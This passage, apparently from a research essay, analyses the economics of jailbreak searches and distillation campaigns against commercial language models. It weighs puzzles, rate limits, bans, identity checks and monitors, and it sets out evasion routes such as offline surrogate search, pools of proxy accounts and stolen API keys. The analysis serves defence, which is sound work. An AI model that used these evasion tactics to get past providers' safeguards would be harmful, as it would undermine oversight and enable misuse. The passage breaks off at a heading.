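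The obvious substitute is the risk score that a provider's filters already give each query. Anthropic acts on such a signal without any puzzle. According to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, its safeguards automatically send many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. When the score strongly indicates that a query is hostile, rerouting or refusing it protects more than a ten-second delay would. When the score is low, the query gets no puzzle or an easy one. That leaves harder puzzles for queries that look somewhat suspicious.

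There is a reasonable argument for puzzles in that band. Wang and colleagues, who work on model theft, point out that heavy legitimate use and theft overlap in volume and content, so providers set their detectors cautiously and let some attackers through. Blocking leaves no option between full access and none. With a milder penalty such as a puzzle, a provider could flag more accounts, because a mistake would harm an honest customer less.

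Their own milder penalty adds random noise to the confidence scores that a flagged account receives. If each reply has fresh noise, an attacker must query the same input at least ten times to cut the noise's variance to a tenth. The noise therefore increases the number of queries needed, while a puzzle increases only the work each query takes.

The rarer hostile queries are, the larger the share of puzzles that honest users would have to solve. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, assumes that between 0.01% and 5% of requests to a commercial model are hostile. Suppose a detector flags 90% of hostile queries and 1% of honest ones, and each flagged query requires a puzzle. At the lower rate, a million queries would include 100 hostile ones. The detector would flag 90 of those and about 10,000 honest queries, so honest users would solve 99% of the puzzles. At the upper rate, they would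 solve about 17%.

A provider may not know its detector's error rate. Lee built a simulator of hostile and honest user sessions and trained a detector on its output. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means the detector flags every attacker and nobody else. The detector scored 0.993 against the simulator's true labels, but 0.313 against the delayed and partly wrong labels that a real safety team would have. The first score probably overstates real performance, since simulated attackers follow the simulator's rules. The second is more useful here, because a provider with labels that poor would struggle to use them to set puzzle difficulty.

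Lee also observes that a single prompt reveals almost nothing about the sender's intent. A prompt that triggers a filter might come from a curious researcher, a typing mistake or the first probe of an attack, and only the pattern of prompts across a whole session tells them apart. This complicates the defense against Sybil accounts that Dziedzic and colleagues proposed, which has to set puzzle difficulty for each query without any history.

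Tying a puzzle's difficulty to the filter's score would also show a searcher how suspicious each candidate looked, and such feedback shortens a search. The provider could make the feedback less precise by using only a few levels of difficulty, or by basing them on activity over a long period, but the puzzles would then be less well matched to each query.

### Ten seconds of computing against the price list

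Without a good signal, everyone gets the same puzzle. Dziedzic and colleagues allowed an honest user's waiting time to double. By that standard, a chatbot reply that takes ten seconds could come with a ten-second puzzle.

Someone who queries a commercial model through its API already pays for each attempt. The fees below are from Anthropic's *Pricing*, for a query with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. The same page lists ordinary computing at $0.05 an hour, for a container in which a model can run code. If that buys one processor core, ten seconds of computing costs $0.00014.

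| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Fee for 10,000 queries | 10,000 ten-second puzzles | Puzzle time that would double the cost of a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $280 | $1.39 | 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $140 | $1.39 | 17 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $70 | $1.39 | 8 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $3.50 | $1.39 | 25 seconds |

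The puzzle adds between 0.5% and 2% to the attacker's bill on the three larger models, and about 40% on Haiku 5.5, the cheapest. If a server core costs one cent an hour, as jsnell estimated, these shares would be one fifth as large. A provider could double the cost of an attempt on Opus 5.5 by doubling its price. Doing this with puzzles instead would make every customer's computer work for 17 minutes per question.

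*TRACE* (2026) offers a convenient yardstick for comparing defences. It divides the average budget spent per forbidden request by the success rate, which gives a cost per successful jailbreak, and then divides that by the same figure for the undefended model. A puzzle leaves the number of attempts unchanged, so it scores

(fee + puzzle cost) ÷ fee,

or 1.01 for Opus 5.5. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's move from its older filters to its production version scores about 3.7, if the counts of 53,000 and 198,000 attempts per find are taken at face value.

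Ten-second puzzles would have added about 9 cents to the $58 cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 with FAR.AI's random search, and about 31 cents to the $278 cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting only first-round attempts. Weaker models need even fewer attempts. In the tests reported in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), most successful jailbreaks of OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models came between the 10th and 50th attempts at each goal, and fifty puzzles cost less than a cent. For two weaker open models, raising the limit from 10 to 20 attempts made little difference.

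A fixed amount of work per query also doesn't account for the computation an attacker does outside the queries. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attacks by their total computation instead of their number of queries. It found that larger models strongly deterred attacks that require heavy computation but offered little protection against attacks that fill in templates, which require little. A puzzle would increase the computation for these template attacks by the largest proportion, but they succeed mainly where few attempts are enough.

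Puzzles could slow an attacker down more than they raise the attacker's bill. Solving 10,000 of them takes 28 hours on one core. A program that needs each reply before it can write the next prompt cannot solve later puzzles in advance, so the puzzles would add over nine hours to a search of 3,400 steps, which is probably about how many the one successful tester of Anthropic's production filters took. But a Hashcash puzzle is easy to divide among cores, so 64 of them would cut the delay to about nine minutes at the same total price. Designers could choose a puzzle that resists division, but Dziedzic and colleagues cite Adam Back's view that this protects little, since an attacker can solve whole puzzles in parallel instead of splitting one. That objection is weaker for a search whose steps depend on each other, although an attacker can still run several searches at once.

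The fee per query is falling. The same query costs 5.25 cents on Claude Opus 4.1, an older model still on sale, and 1.4 cents on Opus 5.5. Anthropic also cut the price of its top model by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Companies that sell access to models compete on price, so they charge less per attempt over time, whereas password operators increase the computation each guess requires.

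### What memory-hardness would change

The $1.39 is the cost for an attacker who solves the puzzles on ordinary rented processors. Special hardware would be far cheaper for a puzzle based on a fast hash such as SHA-256. Ormandy measured two million hashes a second on a small cloud machine, so a puzzle that takes such a machine ten seconds requires 20 million hashes. Blocki and colleagues estimate that a hash costs $7 × 10<sup>−15</sup> on purpose-built chips. An attacker who had chips suited to the puzzle would then pay about a seventh of a cent for ten thousand puzzles, roughly a thousandth of the cost on rented processors.

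A memory-hard puzzle removes most of that discount, but it adds little cost for an attacker who rents ordinary machines. Suppose each rented core comes with 4 GiB of memory. A puzzle that fills 2 GiB for ten seconds uses memory the attacker has already paid for, so 10,000 puzzles still cost $1.39. A puzzle that filled 8 GiB would tie up the memory of two cores and double the price to $2.78, about 2% of the Opus 5.5 fees, but many phones could not run it.

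At best, then, memory-hardness restores the charge to $1.39. That matters for passwords, where computing is the attacker's only expense, but the fee for querying a model is already a hundred times that charge. The provider would also need a puzzle that is easy to check, and Equi-X, which Tor chose for that reason, uses less than 2 MiB of memory.

In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) designed puzzles to slow down AI agents that scrape or overload websites. They rejected ordinary proof-of-work because attackers with graphics cards or hijacked computers can solve it cheaply. Their puzzles are word riddles that need several steps of reasoning and general knowledge, so an agent has to pay for a language model to solve them. Solving a riddle cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating it.

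This makes each request much more expensive than hashing does, but the client's expense is only modestly higher than the server's, whereas a Hashcash server can make a client compute a million hashes while computing only one itself. Human participants spent 11 minutes on a set of riddles and solved only part of it, while a web-browsing agent finished in two to five minutes. Riddles on a chat page would therefore turn away customers before they stopped automated programs.

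### Free access and stolen keys

Puzzles make most sense for free or anonymous chat services, which charge nothing per query, so even $1.39 per 10,000 is an increase. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), a paper on tests that distinguish people from programs, proposes that bulk abuse becomes unprofitable if a task costs a bot more in computing than the bot earns from each request. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not test it.

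The hypothesis is plausible for requests that are worth almost nothing. A ten-second puzzle costs nearly three times the 0.005 cents that a spammer earned per message in 2004. But someone who collected free answers from a model of Opus 5.5's quality and resold them at half the official price would earn 0.7 cents each, about 50 times the cost of the puzzle. At Haiku 5.5's prices, the margin nearly disappears, so puzzles might protect a free service that offers only a small, cheap model.

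Puzzles may also turn away simple programs that never attempt them, as Anubis did at first. This would probably not stop a jailbreak search program, since someone who has already written one can add a puzzle solver.

The fee also fails to deter a thief using a stolen API key, because the customer pays for the queries. Lee cites Pillar Security, a security firm whose decoy servers recorded about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days from people looking for access to language models. A puzzle would make the thief supply computing power, unless the thief could solve it on other people's computers. But the customer's own software would have to solve the same puzzles, and cancelling the key ends the theft completely.

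### Honest developers send more queries than attackers

A jailbreak search needs far more queries than a person using a chat page. Someone who sends 50 messages a day would take 68 days to send 3,400. That gap is wider than the one Laurie and Clayton found for email, where a slow machine could send at most about eight times an average user's daily mail.

A developer can send as many queries as an attacker. Suppose a company's customer-service software sends 100,000 queries a day. It would reach 3,400 in 49 minutes and 198,000, the average number of attempts per find against Anthropic's production filters, in two days. Ten-second puzzles would keep about 12 of the company's cores busy around the clock, adding $14 a day to $1,400 in Opus 5.5 fees. The company could afford that, but the attacker could also afford the 47 cents or so that 3,400 puzzles would cost. If the charge were raised enough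 to deter the attacker, the company would pay about 29 times the attacker's total every day. An attacker could also sign up as a developer.

Commercial pricing favours heavy users. Anthropic charges half price for large batches of queries that don't need immediate answers, and says further volume discounts may be available. A per-query charge that rose with the number of queries would reverse this policy and fall mainly on the provider's best customers.

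### What one success is worth

Under the stopping rule that Blocki and colleagues applied to password crackers, a search that succeeds once per 198,000 attempts at Fable 5.2's prices is profitable if a jailbreak is worth more than about $5,540. Ten-second puzzles would raise that threshold to about $5,570.

Each query would have to cost about $5 to deter someone who valued a successful jailbreak at $1 million. A puzzle that added this cost would take one core about 100 hours to solve, and every user would have to solve one for each question they asked.

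Such valuations are plausible. Lee describes a breach between December 2025 and February 2026 in which one person used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into ten Mexican government bodies and take the records of 195 million identities. Even at a cent each, the records would be worth nearly $2 million. States and terrorist groups may not weigh the expense against a market price.

A jailbreak is more valuable if it can be reused. The security company Sophos warns that one jailbreak could work against the products of every company that builds on the same model. Its researchers have developed a countermeasure called LLM salting, which makes targeted changes to a model's behaviour so that existing jailbreaks stop working. This is closer to what a salt does for passwords than any fee or puzzle is. If it works in practice, it would make a successful jailbreak less valuable, so a smaller fee or an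 easier puzzle would be enough to make an attacker give up.

An attacker who does not need a particular model can also take the search to a company with weaker safeguards. Timm and colleagues warn that people stopped by one model's safeguards could shop around for another. A provider that charged $5 a query would also lose its customers to cheaper rivals.

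## Rate limits, bans and identity checks

Even if a provider cannot increase the computation each attempt requires, it can limit the number of attempts by capping queries per account or closing accounts used for abuse. Faster hardware does not help an attacker get around either measure. Login pages have long used such limits to stop online password guessing.

### Lockout on login pages

NIST requires a service to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. It chose 100 to balance the chance of a lucky guess against the trouble of restoring locked accounts. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a six-digit one-time code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

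Passwords that people choose themselves are much easier to guess. On the curve that Blocki and colleagues fitted to the Yahoo! data, the 100 most popular passwords open roughly 6% of accounts and the top five roughly 3%, so cutting the limit from 100 guesses to five would only halve the number of accounts an attacker opens. NIST relies on the list of forbidden passwords to protect the accounts that a lower limit doesn't. The list should cover whatever an attacker is likely to try before the lockout. Making it much longer than that adds little.

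A strict limit also lets anyone lock the owner out by typing wrong passwords. In *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), a user of ARIN, the North American registry of internet addresses, complained that its website locked accounts after five failures. The user proposed a CAPTCHA or steadily longer waits instead. NIST requires waits for fingerprint and face checks. After five failures, a person must wait at least 30 seconds before each further try, and the check shuts off after 50 failures, so the last 45 tries take over 22 minutes.

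Lockout works because the server can tell when a password is wrong, and honest users enter few wrong ones. A model provider can't count failed attempts as reliably, because a query that advances a jailbreak search may look ordinary and filters sometimes refuse honest questions. Anthropic's production filters refuse 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, someone who sends 50 messages a day would collect 100 mistaken refusals in about 11 years, while a company whose software sends 100,000 queries a day would collect them in two days. The provider could track the share of refused queries instead of the number, but an attacker can lower that share by also sending harmless queries.

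### How long a capped search takes

A cap that applies to all queries avoids the problem of deciding which ones are hostile. It slows a search according to

search time = queries ÷ (rate per account × accounts).

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps on each organisation's API requests per minute, tokens per minute and spending per month. The table shows the limits for Claude Fable 5.2 and how many of the queries priced earlier (1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, at 2.8 cents each) they allow.

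| Tier | Requests per minute | Queries per minute within the token limits | Monthly spending cap | Queries per month within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 200 | $500 | 17,900 |
| Build | 10,000 | 600 | $1,000 | 35,700 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 1,600 | $200,000 | 7.1 million |

The limit of 4,000 requests a minute matters less than the token limit and the monthly spending cap. Each jailbreak found against Anthropic's production filters took an average of 198,000 queries. One Start account would need 16.5 hours to send that many at the token limit, but it would reach its spending cap after about 90 minutes and would need the allowances of 12 different months to finish. One Scale account could send them all in about two hours and use less than 3% of its monthly cap. Twelve Start accounts working together could send them in under an hour and a half.

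The successful tester of those filters probably needed roughly 3,400 queries. A search of that size would take 17 minutes and cost $95 on a single Start account, and no published tier's rate limits would delay it much.

Anthropic assigns tiers according to an organisation's history and standing, because the Start limits are too low for some customers. A company that spends $1,400 a day on queries would exhaust the $500 Start cap in under nine hours. New customers may begin below the Start limits, and the API can reject a sudden jump in use even when the total is within the limit. The tiers resemble Liu and Camp's scheme for email, in which senders with a good record faced easier puzzles. These restrictions make a new account less useful for a large search, but an attacker who can wait, or who obtains an established account, gets the higher limits.

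### What a ban adds to the price of a query

Bans add a second cost, which depends on detection:

accounts lost = queries × chance that a query leads to a ban.

If one hostile query in 1,000 leads to a ban, an attacker loses 198 accounts in a search of 198,000 queries and three or four in a search of 3,400. At one in 100, the losses are 1,980 and 34.

The average cost that bans add to each hostile query is the chance of a ban multiplied by the price of a new account. If the chance is one in 100 and a new account costs $10, bans add ten cents per hostile query, over three times the Fable 5.2 fee. A puzzle would have to take two hours of computing to add as much, and every user would have to solve it. The ban rule harms honest users only if the provider bans them by mistake.

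Those mistakes have to be extremely rare for large customers. If an honest query had one chance in a million of triggering a ban, the company with 100,000 queries a day would lose its account every ten days on average. Automatic bans after a single query are impractical for such customers, so a provider needs a longer record, a warning stage or a human reviewer before it closes the account.

### Accounts by the thousand

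Both formulas give more protection when accounts are hard to get. In 2026 Anthropic published evidence that a well-funded organisation can get thousands of them. The evidence comes from cases of model copying (distillation), and the counts and attributions are Anthropic's own.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes the 16 million exchanges mentioned earlier to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger campaigns.

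| Campaign | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Moonshot, relaying its own customers' requests for ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 |

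Even on the busiest day, Alibaba's accounts each averaged less than one exchange a minute. Anthropic's current limits for the models involved start at 1,000 requests a minute, so a cap on each account would hardly have constrained the campaign. At the accounts' combined peak rate, 198,000 queries would take about 95 minutes.

Bans did not end the campaign either. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July. In a separate letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic put the number of Alibaba's accounts at nearly 25,000, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*.

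People searching for jailbreaks may be able to rent the access they need, though few have Alibaba's resources. The companies usually reached Claude through proxy services, which open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards and then resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

Resale weakens bans in two ways. The reseller loses the account and can spread the cost over many customers, so the person whose queries caused the ban may pay very little of it. A resold account's history also combines several people's queries. The network with 20,000 accounts mixed copying traffic with unrelated requests, which made the copying harder to detect.

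### The trail a search leaves

If a filter checks each query separately, an attacker can fail thousands of times without consequences. But the failed queries are evidence of an attack, and some searches can't avoid producing them. The UK AI Security Institute's search, for example, learned only from which inputs Anthropic's classifiers blocked, so it could not work unless some inputs were blocked.

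In 2019 Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a defence for image classifiers that uses the trail of queries an attacker leaves. An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier often has to send it thousands of slightly altered copies of one picture. The defence stored recent queries, compared each new image with them, and flagged accounts that sent too many similar ones. Jailbreak attempts can vary much more in wording than those pictures did in appearance, so similarity alone is probably a weaker signal for language models.

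Distillation provides the best recent evidence that a provider can detect patterns across language-model queries. In February, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, reveal an attempt to copy the model. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

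One case in Anthropic's September disclosure closely resembles a jailbreak search. An AI company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. At the Opus 5.5 price given earlier, 12,000 queries would cost about $170. Anthropic identified the test from its traffic, but that did not stop the company from using the results.

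Late detection is more useful against model copying than against jailbreak search. Someone copying a model needs a steady supply of answers, so a ban halfway through cuts off the rest. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign, which reached over 13 million exchanges, while it was still running. A jailbreak search may take only hours, and the prompt it finds can work from any account. If the provider notices the search a day later, it can find the successful prompt in its logs and patch the weakness, but the attacker may already have used the prompt.

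### When an unreliable monitor is enough

Finding a jailbreak is usually only the start of a harmful project. If the project needs many answers, a monitor can miss most hostile queries and still catch the person who sends them. By the formula given earlier for retrying a jailbreak, a monitor with an independent 3% chance of catching each hostile query would have a 99% chance of catching someone who needs 150 answers. Here the provider needs only one detection, so the model itself does not have to resist jailbreaks very well.

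The provider can have people check the most suspicious queries if it monitors a small, specialised service. On a biology service with 100,000 queries a day, reviewing the most suspicious 0.1% means reading 100 a day. Reviewing the same share of all queries to a popular general-purpose model would take a far larger staff.

The weakest assumption is that the monitor's chances of catching each query are independent. A jailbreak that gets one query past the monitor will often get the next 149 past it too. Running several monitors of different designs makes this less likely, since one prompt would have to get past all of them every time. Even if each person who tried to obtain 150 answers had a 99% chance of being caught, about two out of 200 would finish undetected. The argument fails completely if one or two answers are enough to cause the harm, or if someone can return under a new name after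 every ban.

### Turning delay into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could estimate whether filters and bans together reduce risk enough to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also proposes using safety cases to justify releasing models that people could misuse.

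The attacker in Clymer and colleagues' example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. A hypothetical developer measures how much the safeguards would delay this person:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what the novice would need to ask.
2. Testers try to get answers by any means a novice could use, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets. The developer records how many requests each tester fulfils over time and scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the unguarded model's.
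3. The developer does not actually ban the testers, since that would waste their time and make the results erratic. It tells them when a ban would have occurred and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team determines the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't use.
4. The developer combines the total delay with estimates of how long attackers would persist.

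The last step uses the equation

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

Here *r* is the number of requests fulfilled so far, *Q* is how many a novice would make per day with an unguarded model, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. *p*<sub>pre</sub> is the chance of success after a given time without safeguards, and *p*<sub>post</sub> is the chance with them. The equation means that an attacker who gets the same answers has the same chance of success, but reaches it *E*(*r*) later.

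For each case, the expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success across the amounts of time attackers are willing to spend. The developer subtracts the harm expected without releasing the model to get the risk that the release adds.

Bans enter the estimate by adding time to an attack. Suppose a plan needs 90 answers at three a day, so it takes 30 days with an unguarded model. If the provider bans the attacker after every nine answers, the attacker needs nine replacement accounts to finish. If each takes two days to obtain, the plan takes 48 days instead of 30. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only a fifth for 48, the bans reduce the number who finish by 60%.

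The developer keeps testing after release, because new jailbreaks may appear. If it estimates that risk will exceed the acceptable level, it must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their illustrative settings, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because novices partway through a project still needed time to finish it. A month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause the harm within days.

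Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they report no measurements of a real system. The model also measures the burden on an attacker only in time. An attacker can leave an automated search running overnight, so a day of searching may take much less than a day of the attacker's work. An attacker can also save time by buying a jailbreak or an account. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer partly addresses this by buying jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

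### Identity checks and access by application

The two-day delay in that example would shrink to minutes if anyone could open another account with a new email address. Identity checks are meant to prevent this by making a second account harder to get. They also allow the provider to report a serious offender to the police.

According to its September disclosure, Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country where Claude is not available. It bans accounts that fail. In February it said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

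Access to the strongest models can be restricted further. Anthropic's November 2026 launch announcement describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An attacker who wants Mythos must therefore deceive a reviewer or compromise an approved organisation, and opening a thousand accounts with stolen cards does not help with either.

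By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the public. This is encouraging but weak evidence that vetting works. A small group of approved users would probably produce few attempts anyway, and Anthropic can report only those it detects.

Restricting one model may also send attackers to another. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another US company. Zhipu's employees chose those two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

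An identity check also doesn't identify a thief who uses someone else's account, even if the provider verified the account's owner correctly. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### What honest users pay

A mistaken ban can do more harm than a mistaken refusal, because it can shut down a company's product instead of withholding one answer. A thief's jailbreak search with a stolen API key could also get the victim banned, much as someone can lock a stranger out of an account by typing wrong passwords. A provider can reduce the damage by suspending the key instead of the whole account, or by asking for identification before it imposes a ban, but both give an attacker more time.

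Detection across queries also requires a provider to keep prompts and link them to payment details, internet addresses and the activity of other accounts. This can expose a lot of private information. The traffic Anthropic examined in its investigation of distillation included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people who had used other companies' models and presumably did not know that Anthropic would receive their conversations. Anthropic could describe how one of them had analysed surveillance footage of a particular person.

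Identity checks exclude people who lack accepted documents or have good reason not to give them to an AI company. Country restrictions exclude honest users along with the companies they target. Access by application favours established institutions, since an independent security researcher or a virology student may have no organisation to apply through. They may then have access only to a less capable model, even if their work is entirely defensive.

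## Search on models the defender cannot see

Caps, bans and identity checks act only on queries that reach the provider. An attacker can avoid most of these controls by first searching on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Nobody counts the attempts on this surrogate, and there is no account to close. The attacker then sends the target only the prompts that worked on the surrogate and hopes they work there too.

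Bcrypt slows offline password guessing even though the defender cannot see the guesses. A work factor on queries to a language model does not slow a jailbreak search that runs offline.

### Why a stolen hash keeps its work factor

A thief can test a guess against a stolen bcrypt hash only by running bcrypt at the cost setting stored with it. A faster function such as MD5 wouldn't show whether the guess is right, because the MD5 hash of the right password has no recognisable relation to the stored bcrypt hash.

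A surrogate model can stand in for the target because models often fail on the same prompts. A prompt that defeats the surrogate is only somewhat more likely than others to defeat the target, but that is enough to narrow the search. The attacker picks the surrogate and the hardware, so the provider cannot influence how much time or memory each attempt on the surrogate takes.

Passwords have a similar weakness because people reuse them. If another site stored the same password with MD5, a thief can crack that hash with very little computation and then try the password once against the bcrypt hash. Raising the bcrypt work factor barely helps, because it slows only that one guess.

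### Splitting the attacker's bill

The cost of a search that uses a surrogate has two parts:

total cost = offline attempts × attacker's own cost + online queries × the defender's charge

The defender's charge is the fee for a query plus the cost of any puzzle. It has no effect on the first part.

Offline attempts can be very cheap. In mid-October 2026, an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals and had a median advertised price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If one H100 ran a small model at 5,000 tokens a second, it would make 12,000 attempts of 1,500 tokens each in an hour. At $2.74 an hour, each attempt would cost about 0.02 cents. A query of that size to Claude Fable 5.2 costs 2.8 cents, over 100 times as much.

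Suppose an attacker spends $20 on 100,000 offline attempts and collects a large pool of prompts that work on the surrogate. The attacker then tries them on the target, at 3 cents each, until one succeeds. If a share *t* of the pool also works on the target, this takes 1/*t* queries on average.

| Share of prompts that transfer | Online queries per success | Online cost | Total cost | Defender's share of the total | Total if the defender's charge rises tenfold |
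|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $0.06 | $20.06 | 0.3% | $20.60 |
| 10% | 10 | $0.30 | $20.30 | 1.5% | $23 |
| 1% | 100 | $3 | $23 | 13% | $50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $30 | $50 | 60% | $320 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $300 | $320 | 94% | $3,020 |

A tenfold increase in the work required per prompt raises the attacker's total work by only 13% when one prompt in ten transfers, but nearly tenfold when one in 10,000 does.

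The table assumes that the attacker pays for the offline search only once. If every new candidate needed its own 1,000 offline attempts, costing 20 cents, the defender's share would be 13% at any transfer rate, because poor transfer would raise both parts of the cost by the same factor. Real searches probably fall between these two cases.

An attacker has no reason to use a surrogate if searching directly on the target is cheaper. At 3 cents per query, a direct search would cost $102 for 3,400 queries, roughly the number the successful tester of Anthropic's production filters needed. In the example, the surrogate saves money if more than about one prompt in 2,700 transfers to the target. Raising the charge per query makes the surrogate more attractive.

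Searching offline also hides most of the search from the provider. An attacker who needs only ten online queries will usually finish without losing an account, even if one hostile query in 100 leads to a ban.

### How well jailbreaks transfer

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) made transfer a prominent worry. It reported that short, apparently nonsensical strings that a program had found using open models could also make commercial chatbots answer forbidden requests. If this had stayed true of every new model, attackers would be in the top rows of the table and a work factor on each query would hardly matter. Later studies found that transfer varies greatly with the models and the type of attack.

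*JailBound* (November 2026) reports the highest recent rates. The researchers used Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, as the surrogate and did not adapt the resulting attacks to the other models. On average, the attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which were at least a year old by November. The rates were higher on two small open models from outside the Qwen family, at 41.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and 43.9% on Gemma 3 9B. Success also varied with the type of request. On Claude, the rate was 16.1% for one set of requests and 25.5% for the other.

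At a 20.8% success rate, an attacker would need about five queries per success. However, some of these successes may not be due to the search, because models answer some requests in such tests without any attack.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested image-based attacks on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the surrogate. Compared with plain requests, the paper's own attack raised the share of harmful answers from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and lowered it from 30% to 20% on Claude. Two older attacks, tested for comparison, failed to beat plain requests on either model.

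Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 30% of plain requests, with no attack, which is higher than the 20.8% that *JailBound* counts as transfer to the same model. The two papers used different tests, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but a raw transfer rate is clearly not very informative without the rate for plain requests.

The image study attributes its poor results to the commercial models being at least ten times as large as its surrogate. The researchers couldn't afford to test a surrogate of similar size to those models. If size is the cause, an attacker can improve transfer by paying for a larger surrogate, which would increase the attacker's offline costs.

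*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters, which gave 380 ordered pairs of surrogate and target. The more similarly two models represented text internally, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair had low transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had high transfer. Having an unusual model therefore probably helps a provider, but the provider can't rely on it for protection.

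Transfer also depends on the request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 10,000 of the nonsense strings for each model it studied and found more transfer for requests that triggered less of the internal activity associated with refusing. A test full of borderline requests would therefore tend to show more transfer than one limited to requests that every model strongly resists.

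For newer deployed models, the closest evidence on transfer comes from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026). Ready-made templates almost never worked on either model. Attacks that used a branching search and adapted to the target's replies succeeded in 8.52% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Fable 5. A success required votes from at least four of five judges. This is not a direct test of transfer, because the templates did not come from a search on a surrogate. But like transferred prompts, they are fixed before the attacker contacts the target. The gap suggests that attackers need feedback from these models themselves, and a per-query work requirement would apply to the queries that provide it.

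### What a surrogate lacks

A surrogate usually shows only how a model has been trained to respond to a prompt. Timm and colleagues note that providers of hosted models usually add further layers of defence. A prompt that transfers to the target model may still be blocked by the provider's filters, which the attacker can't test offline.

Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks about twentyfold. Suppose 20% of the prompts found on a surrogate would work on an unfiltered target, and similar filters cut that rate by the same factor. About 1% would then work, so the attacker would need around 100 online queries per success instead of five. At 3 cents per query, the online cost of a success would rise from 15 cents to $3. Without filters, the charge per query would have to rise twentyfold to have the same effect, and honest users would pay it too. Filters also make any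 charge more effective, because the attacker has to do more of the search online.

The surrogate also keeps no account history, so the attacker can't use it to learn how many suspicious queries the provider will tolerate and has to find out by risking real accounts.

The target may also change while the attacker is searching. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence against the nonsense-string attacks, compared models with versions further trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of added parameters. Strings that worked well on one version almost never worked on the other. A provider that retrains its model slightly at intervals might therefore stop prompts from working if an attacker has tuned them closely to an earlier version or a near copy.

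This seems to conflict with the finding that similar models share jailbreaks, since a lightly adjusted model should closely resemble the original. The type of attack may explain the conflict. A nonsense string can depend on fine details of one model, while a jailbreak in ordinary language may exploit something many models have in common. If so, small updates would be much less effective against ordinary-language jailbreaks.

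### Why a fixed charge loses force

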